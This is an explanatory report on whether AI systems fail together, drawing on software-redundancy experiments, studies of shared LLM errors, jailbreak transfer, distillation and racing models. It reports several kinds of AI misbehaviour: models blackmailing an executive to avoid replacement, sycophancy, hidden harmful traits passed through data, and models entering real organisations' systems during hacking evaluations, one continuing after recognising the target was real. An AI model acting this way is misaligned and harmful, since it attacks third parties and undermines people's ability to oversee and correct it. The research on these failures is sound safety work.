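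Programs that shared a mistake didn't always fail together, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree when two angles are almost equal. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

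### What the critics said

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles, attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs, lower than any rate the UCLA group had published for its own programs. They also doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults, because testers may forget the same cases that programmers tend to forget.

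Avizienis and his colleagues also pointed to their own study of flight control software, in which identical faults were rare. But they counted faults in the programs instead of measuring how often the programs failed together, so they hadn't tested independence. The programmers also had to use the algorithms given in a 64-page specification, so their programs couldn't differ much.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion. The team included Knight, but also John Kelly, one of the critics.

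The size of the effect is less certain. Bishop points out that the missile task may be close to a worst case because of the way it combines conditions. If a result is true whenever any one of several conditions is true, a mistake in one condition shows up only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Failures can therefore coincide even when the underlying mistakes are unrelated. In a later study of flight control software, with better specifications and much more testing, a voting group of three programs failed on average about 13 times less often than a single program.

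Voting also reduced failures in the original experiment. Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 in a million for single programs and 40 in a million for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 1 in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs, but would have underestimated their failure rate by a factor of about 40.

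An error of that size could be disastrous in an aircraft, where regulators expect critical systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. That is more than 100,000 years, far longer than anyone can run a test, so Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

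### The same task, given to AI

N-version programming never became common, partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. *Coding agents*, AI systems that write, run and correct programs largely by themselves, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment using these agents and the original specification.

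The researchers used 23 models across five coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs that followed.

The other 21 programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates how closely the failures matched, because one very bad program accounts for most of the expected 115. Among the Pascal programs alone, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about three expected. In 121 of the 210 pairs of faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different coding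 tools.

Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

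Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. The average failure rate fell from 387 in a million for single programs to 131 in a million for groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so the gain from voting looks much smaller without it. Two programs can overrule a third that is wrong, but voting is much less effective when two of the three share a mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. Thorough testing beforehand would allow the worst program to be thrown out, leaving less to gain from voting.

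The experiment covers a single task, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that the exact counts would probably change if they ran it again.

### A wider test

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, formed groups of three and five from the rest, and took a vote within each group.

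To measure the benefit, they compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

effectiveness = actual gain / gain under independence

A score of 1 would mean voting helped as much as independence predicts, and 0 that it didn't help at all. The average was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. The chance of solving a problem completely rose from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five.

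Using different models helped more than anything else the researchers varied. Groups of three programs from the same model scored 0.27, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed models. Mixing programming languages made a smaller difference, and changing the instructions hardly mattered, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. The best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.59 in groups of three.

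But even the most reliable pair of models, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Adding a weaker model to a strong one can hurt more than it helps, because the weaker model's votes count too. A user who knows which model is best may be better off using only that one. Mixing models is more useful to someone who doesn't know which is best, or who fears that the best one has a serious undiscovered flaw.

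Some failures that looked different had the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same mistake. They relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in the grid. Counting failure patterns can therefore make a set of programs look more varied than it is.

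Eckhardt and Lee's model points to a limitation of the effectiveness score, which is measured against a form of independence that treats every test of a given program as equally hard. A low score could therefore mean that the models learned the same bad habits, or just that some tests are hard for any program. Users' programs fail together in either case, but the cause affects whether more varied developers would help, because different training could remove shared habits but might do little about problems that are hard for everyone. The researchers also left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost. The stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, so the best current models might do better than these averages.

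### When one cause brings down everything

Nuclear engineers have a simpler way to allow for shared failures. A reactor may have several backup generators, but a flood or a bad batch of fuel can stop them all. The *beta-factor model* divides each system's failures into two kinds. A fraction b come from causes that bring down every system at once, and the rest happen independently. If each system fails with probability p, the chance that all n systems fail is approximately

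P(all n fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first doesn't change. The table shows the results for systems that each fail 10% of the time.

| Number of systems | No shared failures (b = 0) | A tenth shared (b = 0.1) | Three tenths shared (b = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
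| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

With b = 0.3, a second system cuts the chance of total failure from 10% to 3.5%. Adding three more lowers it only to 3%, and no number of systems can bring it below that. Shared control limits rivals' ability to resist a power grab in the same way.

The formula applies when one working system is enough and the user can tell which one is working, but not when any one failure is enough to cause harm. It also assumes that a shared cause makes either every system fail or none. This is accurate for a power cut at a shared data centre, but less so for a hard question, which some models may get wrong and others right. In the earlier example, where half of all programs fail on hard inputs, the chance that every program fails drops from 0.25% with two programs to about 0.03% with five. Adding programs keeps reducing the risk, but much more slowly than if their failures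 were independent.

Hardware engineers keep b low by looking for causes that could affect every part and changing the design to remove them, rather than by relying on separate design teams. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the table, two systems that share a tenth of their failures both fail 1.8% of the time, while five systems that share three tenths all fail 3% of the time. If two AI developers already exist, making their systems less alike could therefore give more protection than adding three more developers that share the same weaknesses.

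## Do models from different developers share their failures, and why?

Public leaderboards rank AI models by their scores on fixed sets of questions, and many also publish each model's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two of these leaderboards to compare the mistakes of more than 350 models. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online, 349 models answered 12,032.

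When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had nine wrong answers, and there the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Coming from the same company raised two models' match rate by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies matched about 60% of the time, and the researchers' equation predicts about 74% when both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Most of what makes models alike therefore seems to be shared across companies.

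On Helm, a Google model and one from Writer, a much smaller company, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the company name on a model can be poor evidence of where it came from.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which employers use language models to rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so not all of that 20% is error. But an applicant ranked low by one company's model has less chance of being ranked high by another's than the number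 of models suggests.

### How much agreement is ordinary?

Comparing models with random guessing exaggerates how alike they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and models that get it wrong choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models choosing separately would match on

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

or 54% of occasions, without any special connection between them. As with the coding experiments, the results alone can't show whether a wrong answer would tempt any model or whether these models all learned it from the same web pages.

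Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different distortion. Two very accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right. The researchers' measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of that accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and 1 is the maximum.

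If two models each get 90 out of 100 four-option questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81% of questions and to give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, for an expected agreement of about 0.813. If instead 7 of each model's 10 mistakes fall on the same questions, and the models choose the same wrong answer on 5 of those 7, they agree on 87 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Their observed agreement is then 0.92, which gives a CAPA of about 0.57. An older measure that ignored which wrong answer each model chose would give 0.67. CAPA can also use the probability a model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as disagreeing completely.

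Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both teams studied models from early 2025 or before. In a more recent study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether the way a model writes could predict which other models it fails with. Their 38 models included GPT-5.6.

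They asked each model to answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and then compressed the answers in pairs, much as a computer shrinks a file. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves space. For texts x and y with compressed sizes C(x) and C(y), the distance between them is

[C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes alone and the two together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters in each text, measured the distance again, and removed the part that the shuffled texts could account for. The remainder reflected the order of the characters rather than how often each one appears.

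The models also took ten exams on other subjects. For these, Tieman and Markou set a stricter baseline than Kim's by using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer mistakes, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten exams, though on six the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero. Excess shared error was 0.167 among the fifth of pairs that wrote most alike and about half that, 0.086, among the fifth that wrote least alike.

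This suggests a test a buyer could run without seeing inside either model. The test is rough because a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs. Tieman and Markou compared existing pairs and did not check whether choosing models that write differently makes a group more reliable. Even their most different pairs shared more mistakes than the baseline predicted.

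### When models judge or forecast

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, and Naam's proposal that companies check each other's AI depends on this practice. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges, each marking other models' answers right or wrong without an answer key. An Alibaba judge marked 71% of a smaller Alibaba model's answers as correct and 67% of a Meta model's, even though the Meta model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

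Favouritism also extended to models from other companies. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the mistake as correct. A checker from a different company is therefore most likely to miss the errors that both models share, and perhaps nobody else is looking for those errors.

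Forecasting is a harder test because the answer doesn't exist when people ask the question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared their probabilities with what happened. The correlation between each pair's errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, and the paper concluded that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

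These figures are less alarming than they look. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so both models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If two people independently picked every forecast at random between 10% and 90%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.82 even though their forecasts were unrelated.

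All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared fault. Some models may also have seen the outcomes during training, although removing the questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the correlations. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar use of human feedback and similar design as possible causes, but didn't try to separate them.

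### Harmful behaviour is a different kind of failure

A model usually gets a chemistry question wrong because it lacks knowledge, but when it helps someone commit a crime or deceives its user, the cause is normally how its developer trained it to behave. Two models could have exactly the same gaps in chemistry and still differ in what they refuse to do, so exam results can't show whether their safety failures coincide.

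Fewer studies compare harmful behaviour directly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one test, the model could read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail him in the standard version of the test.

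The result makes it hard to blame blackmail on one company's methods, but it doesn't measure how correlated the models' failures are. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they compared blackmail rates within a single scenario, while measuring correlation requires many scenarios.

Attacks on models give more direct evidence of shared failures. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and one that works on several companies' models is a common cause of their failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, and attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others.

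Models from different developers seem to share failures partly because they share lineage. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 models and found that jailbreaks transferred more easily between models that processed ordinary text in similar ways. They then trained one model to imitate another using only harmless prompts, and more jailbreaks transferred. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing models because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. A developer that trains a model on a rival's answers to harmless questions could therefore also acquire some of the rival model's weaknesses to attack.

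### The parts that models share

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named the *component-sharing hypothesis*, the idea that if organisations build their systems from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, the systems will tend to fail the same people. To test it, they divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were unrelated. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 2%, the ratio is 20.

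Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio in their experiments. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised them. Much depended on how developers adapted the base. Adding a small new part to an unchanged base produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Models that two companies build from the same base may therefore share fewer failures if both companies do enough further training.

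The mathematics in Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, helps explain why data matters so much. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and three developers train on the same 1,000 cases. The chance that the data contain no rare case is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If three developers train on the same 1,000 cases and none of those cases is of the rare kind, all three models may fail on every rare case, because they had no examples to learn the difference from. Training ten more models on the same data wouldn't help. If each developer had collected its own 1,000 cases, the chance that all three missed the rare kind would be only about 5%. Other failures come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers it starts with. For those failures, training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right.

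Frontier developers don't train on identical data, but they all use large parts of the public web, which now contains a great deal of text written by their own models. A model can therefore learn from a rival model's outputs even if its developer has never used the rival model. DeepSeek acknowledged in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that the web pages it had collected included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and said that R1's base model might have learned from them indirectly, without any deliberate copying.

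Developers also share methods. Most use human ratings to train models to give answers people like. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so each company could have hired its own raters and still ended up with the same fault.

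The most direct link is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and modify. In March 2026 Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, and then acknowledged that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. When SpaceX later bought Cursor, a model built on a Chinese one therefore joined the same corporate group as xAI. The connection would not have appeared in either company's list of shareholders.

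### Accusations of copying

Moonshot is also one of three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of distilling its models without permission. Anthropic's post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other technical records, which outsiders can't inspect.

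Earlier that month OpenAI had told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. In April the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims. China's embassy in Washington called the American allegations groundless and described them as an attack on China's progress in AI. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning, but that denial was about R1, which came out a year before these accusations, so it doesn't address them.

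Both American companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic used its post to argue for restricting chip sales to China, so they have a motive to exaggerate. Their figures could still be right, and if so, they imply very different degrees of dependence. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one late stage of training R1, so the alleged 150,000 exchanges could have had some influence on a later model but could hardly have been its main source. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have mattered much more.

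It is also hard to tell from the number of exchanges which faults a student model would inherit. Anthropic warned that copied models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, since a developer can collect useful answers and leave out the refusals. A distilled model could therefore share Claude's programming mistakes but fail quite differently when someone asks for help with a weapon.

### Traits hidden in numbers

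A student can also pick up traits that don't appear in its training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed an OpenAI model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

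The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. Earlier training had made the teacher give harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time. Students trained on an ordinary model's numbers almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preference for an animal to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could influence each other, apparently because OpenAI had built them from the same starting point.

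The explanation lies in a model's *weights*, the internal values that training adjusts. A teacher and student that are copies of one model start with identical weights. Changing the teacher's weights so that it prefers owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Learning to imitate those numbers shifts the student's weights in a similar direction, which moves it toward preferring owls too. In a student that started with different weights, imitating the same numbers wouldn't cause the same shift. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small step of training.

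If this limit holds, a Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers would copy what those answers contain but wouldn't pick up unrelated traits hidden in them. Hidden traits could spread more easily among companies that start from the same open-weight model, or from one model to the next within a single company, which is the route a secret loyalty would need. But the limit may not hold. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) reported that ordinary text, unlike lists of numbers, could carry a hidden attitude between different families of models, even when the people filtering the text knew how it had been altered.

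### Suppliers of data

Specialist contractors write and grade many of the examples used in the later stages of training. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor have each worked for several leading American developers. If a contractor tells its staff to reward long, confident answers, every developer that buys those ratings may end up with a model that gives overconfident answers. Developers rarely disclose which contractor supplied which data, so outsiders can't easily measure the effect.

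Customers sometimes leave when a supplier's independence changes. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and OpenAI and Google then cut back or ended their work with Scale. That protected their secrets from a competitor but sent more business to the remaining contractors. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security breach. Meta paused its work with the company, according to *Wired*, while other customers checked whether the breach had exposed their training methods.

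### One test environment, four developers

Developers also share the firms that test their models. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, measures how well unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks, so that developers can decide what safeguards they need. It has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all entered real organisations' computer systems during Irregular's tests.

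On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July.

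OpenAI says Irregular notified it of a similar problem two days later. In early August, Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in its own incident, Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

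News coverage has sometimes run these together with other events of the same summer.

| Developer | What happened | During an Irregular test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Three Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | Yes |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website that it treated as part of the test | Yes |
| Meta | A model hacked an outside service | Yes |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | Yes |
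| OpenAI | Agents attacked Hugging Face in July | No |
| OpenAI | Unusual activity during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body | No |

The instructions in Irregular's tests told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November that the firm had not configured the controls that should have isolated the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. In one scenario, Irregular had also given its imaginary target a name that matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several customers went after that address in a small fraction of runs. OpenAI describes the same coincidence in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in part.

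Models from four developers could reach real systems because of the misconfiguration, and some of them reached the same system because of the matching name. Differences in the models' training would have done little to prevent either. Constantin calls the four announcements, which came over seven weeks, substantially one problem at one supplier, though a reader might reasonably have taken them for four separate failures of control.

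Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how much the incidents have in common. Irregular says the disclosures all arose from "a single evaluation scenario" and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says each of its three incidents happened in a different scenario, and only one involved the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". His distinction fits Anthropic's account better than it fits Irregular's.

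The open connection also can't explain what the models did once there were signs that their targets were real. The same company had trained all three models and the same fault had exposed them, but they behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

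Anthropic warns against drawing much from six runs in three different scenarios. The other developers have published less, so outsiders can't compare how often each developer's models stopped. Irregular says such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that the site with the matching name was so poorly protected that most frontier models could break into it. This suggests the models share a skill. Finding out whether they also share a tendency to keep going would require a controlled test, with the same scenario and warning signs for every model.

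A second testing firm with its own environment would probably not have made the same mistake at the same time. It might also catch a dangerous ability that Irregular's tests miss. If four developers rely on one firm's result, they could all release a model with the same undetected problem. Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice the open connection from April until late July. Anthropic then found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to read the records.

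## When does more independence raise the danger?

More independence raises the danger when a single failure can cause a catastrophe. If five companies each keep a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a thief needs to steal only one, and is more likely to get in somewhere if the companies' security fails independently than if it tends to fail together. Independence makes people safer when a single success can prevent the harm, as when a hospital has five AI models check a prescription and any one of them can save the patient by flagging a lethal dose.

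Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, then

P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

P(all five fail) = 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all five developers fail or none does, so both chances are 5%. The middle row of the table uses the beta-factor model from nuclear engineering, with 30% of each developer's failures coming from a shared cause.

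| Relation between failures | At least one fails | All five fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| Three tenths shared | 18% | 1.5% |
| Perfectly correlated | 5% | 5% |

The average number of failures is about the same in every row, at 0.25 per year. Correlation only changes whether they happen together. Independence is safer if people could recover from one failure but not from five at once, and more dangerous if they couldn't survive even one. Still, making developers alike is a poor defence against a single fatal failure. Cutting each developer's risk from 5% to 1% lowers the chance of at least one failure to 4.9%, even if the developers stay fully independent.

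The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In his *weakest-link* case, each landowner on a low-lying island builds part of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so if four owners build to five metres and one stops at two, everyone is protected only to two metres. In his *best-shot* case, several batteries defend a city against one incoming missile, and the city survives if the best shot hits it.

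Hirshleifer asked how much people would contribute in each case. An islander gains nothing by building a wall higher than the lowest one on the island, but can't leave the work to others, because a gap in any wall floods everyone. If one good battery can stop the missile, the rest are unnecessary, so each owner is tempted to let somebody else pay.

Protecting dangerous models from theft is mostly a weakest-link problem, so money may do more good at the worst-protected developer than at the best-protected one. Finding a secret loyalty in a military model is closer to a best-shot problem, because only one team has to succeed. The comparison with the sea wall isn't exact, since the developer with the weakest security may also have the least dangerous model.

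### Races make each team less careful

The figures above assume that each developer's risk stays at 5%, however many rivals it has. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops that assumption in a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is x − s. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

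A team that cuts its precautions gains speed but makes any AI it builds more dangerous. That danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens 1 time in n when there are n equally matched teams. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the two effects balance at

s = μ / (n × e)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, once there are enough teams for safety to fall below its maximum.

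If every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader needs only enough speed to stop the second team from overtaking it. Its safety is then its lead divided by e, again capped at 1. Extra teams tend to shrink that lead. The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
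| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding a team sometimes reduces the danger. Suppose teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing (e = 0.1), with μ = 1. The chance of disaster falls from 39% with two teams to 37.5% with three, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions. It then rises to about 40% with five.

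Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers, and the model leaves out customers and regulators. It also assumes that one team wins everything, whereas today's developers have sold competing products for years. Its conclusion depends on rivals being close, badly wanting to beat each other, and being slowed down by precautions, and these conditions may not hold.

### The most optimistic developer decides

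The number of developers can matter even when they aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. All of them want to do good, but whether the discovery becomes public depends on the most optimistic of them.

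Suppose several developers are deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking. Publication would do harm and couldn't be undone, but each developer misjudges its value by a random amount. If the typical error is as large as the harm, and errors follow a bell curve, each developer has about a 16% chance of thinking publication is a good idea. With five developers judging separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

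If all five shared the same evidence and made the same error, the chance would stay at 16%. If they judged separately but followed a majority vote, it would fall to 3%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore suggest that people in this position be less willing to act alone, and talk to the others first or defer to the group's view.

Deferring to the group is harmful when it blocks a good action that most members wrongly oppose. Suppose five rivals see signs of a power grab, and each has a 16% chance of judging that it should go public. At least one speaks out 58% of the time if each acts on its own judgment, but only 3% of the time if they follow the majority. A rule that prevents a reckless release could therefore also prevent the only company willing to warn the public from doing so.

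### Can competition reward safety?

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single Western project would involve less racing than several, but doubt that the difference would be large. Teams inside one project can race each other. A government can also restrain several companies without merging them, for example by requiring approval before they train a much more capable model. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and build safer products, provided customers want safety and can recognise it.

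Customers can recognise some kinds of safety much better than others. A company will soon notice if a coding agent deletes its files, and may switch to another developer. But it can't easily tell whether the same agent would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it would lose little by using the agent until someone made one. Competition should therefore improve reliability more than it improves protection against rare disasters that mainly harm other people.

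Amodei describes another incentive, competition for recruits, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this and gives no figures. He also admits that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field.

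Hadshar and Davidson point out that pooling American chips through a merger might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down later. But China might speed up in response, and pausing a project created to beat China could be politically hard. The effect on theft is also uncertain, since a single project would have fewer systems to secure but would attract more determined thieves.

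Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues for a temporary monopoly. A group of mostly democratic countries would fund one project and ban other frontier training, so that the project could slow down for a few months at a time without being overtaken. The author has since become more hesitant about this proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what people intend.

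### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safeguards hadn't kept up. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

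The racing model predicts this kind of rule, since a leader takes more precautions when its lead is longer. Anthropic's rivals had no power over its decisions, yet the policy made its restraint depend on how close they were. In June the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is good evidence of how Anthropic justifies its choices, but a company that wants to keep training has a reason to blame its competitors.

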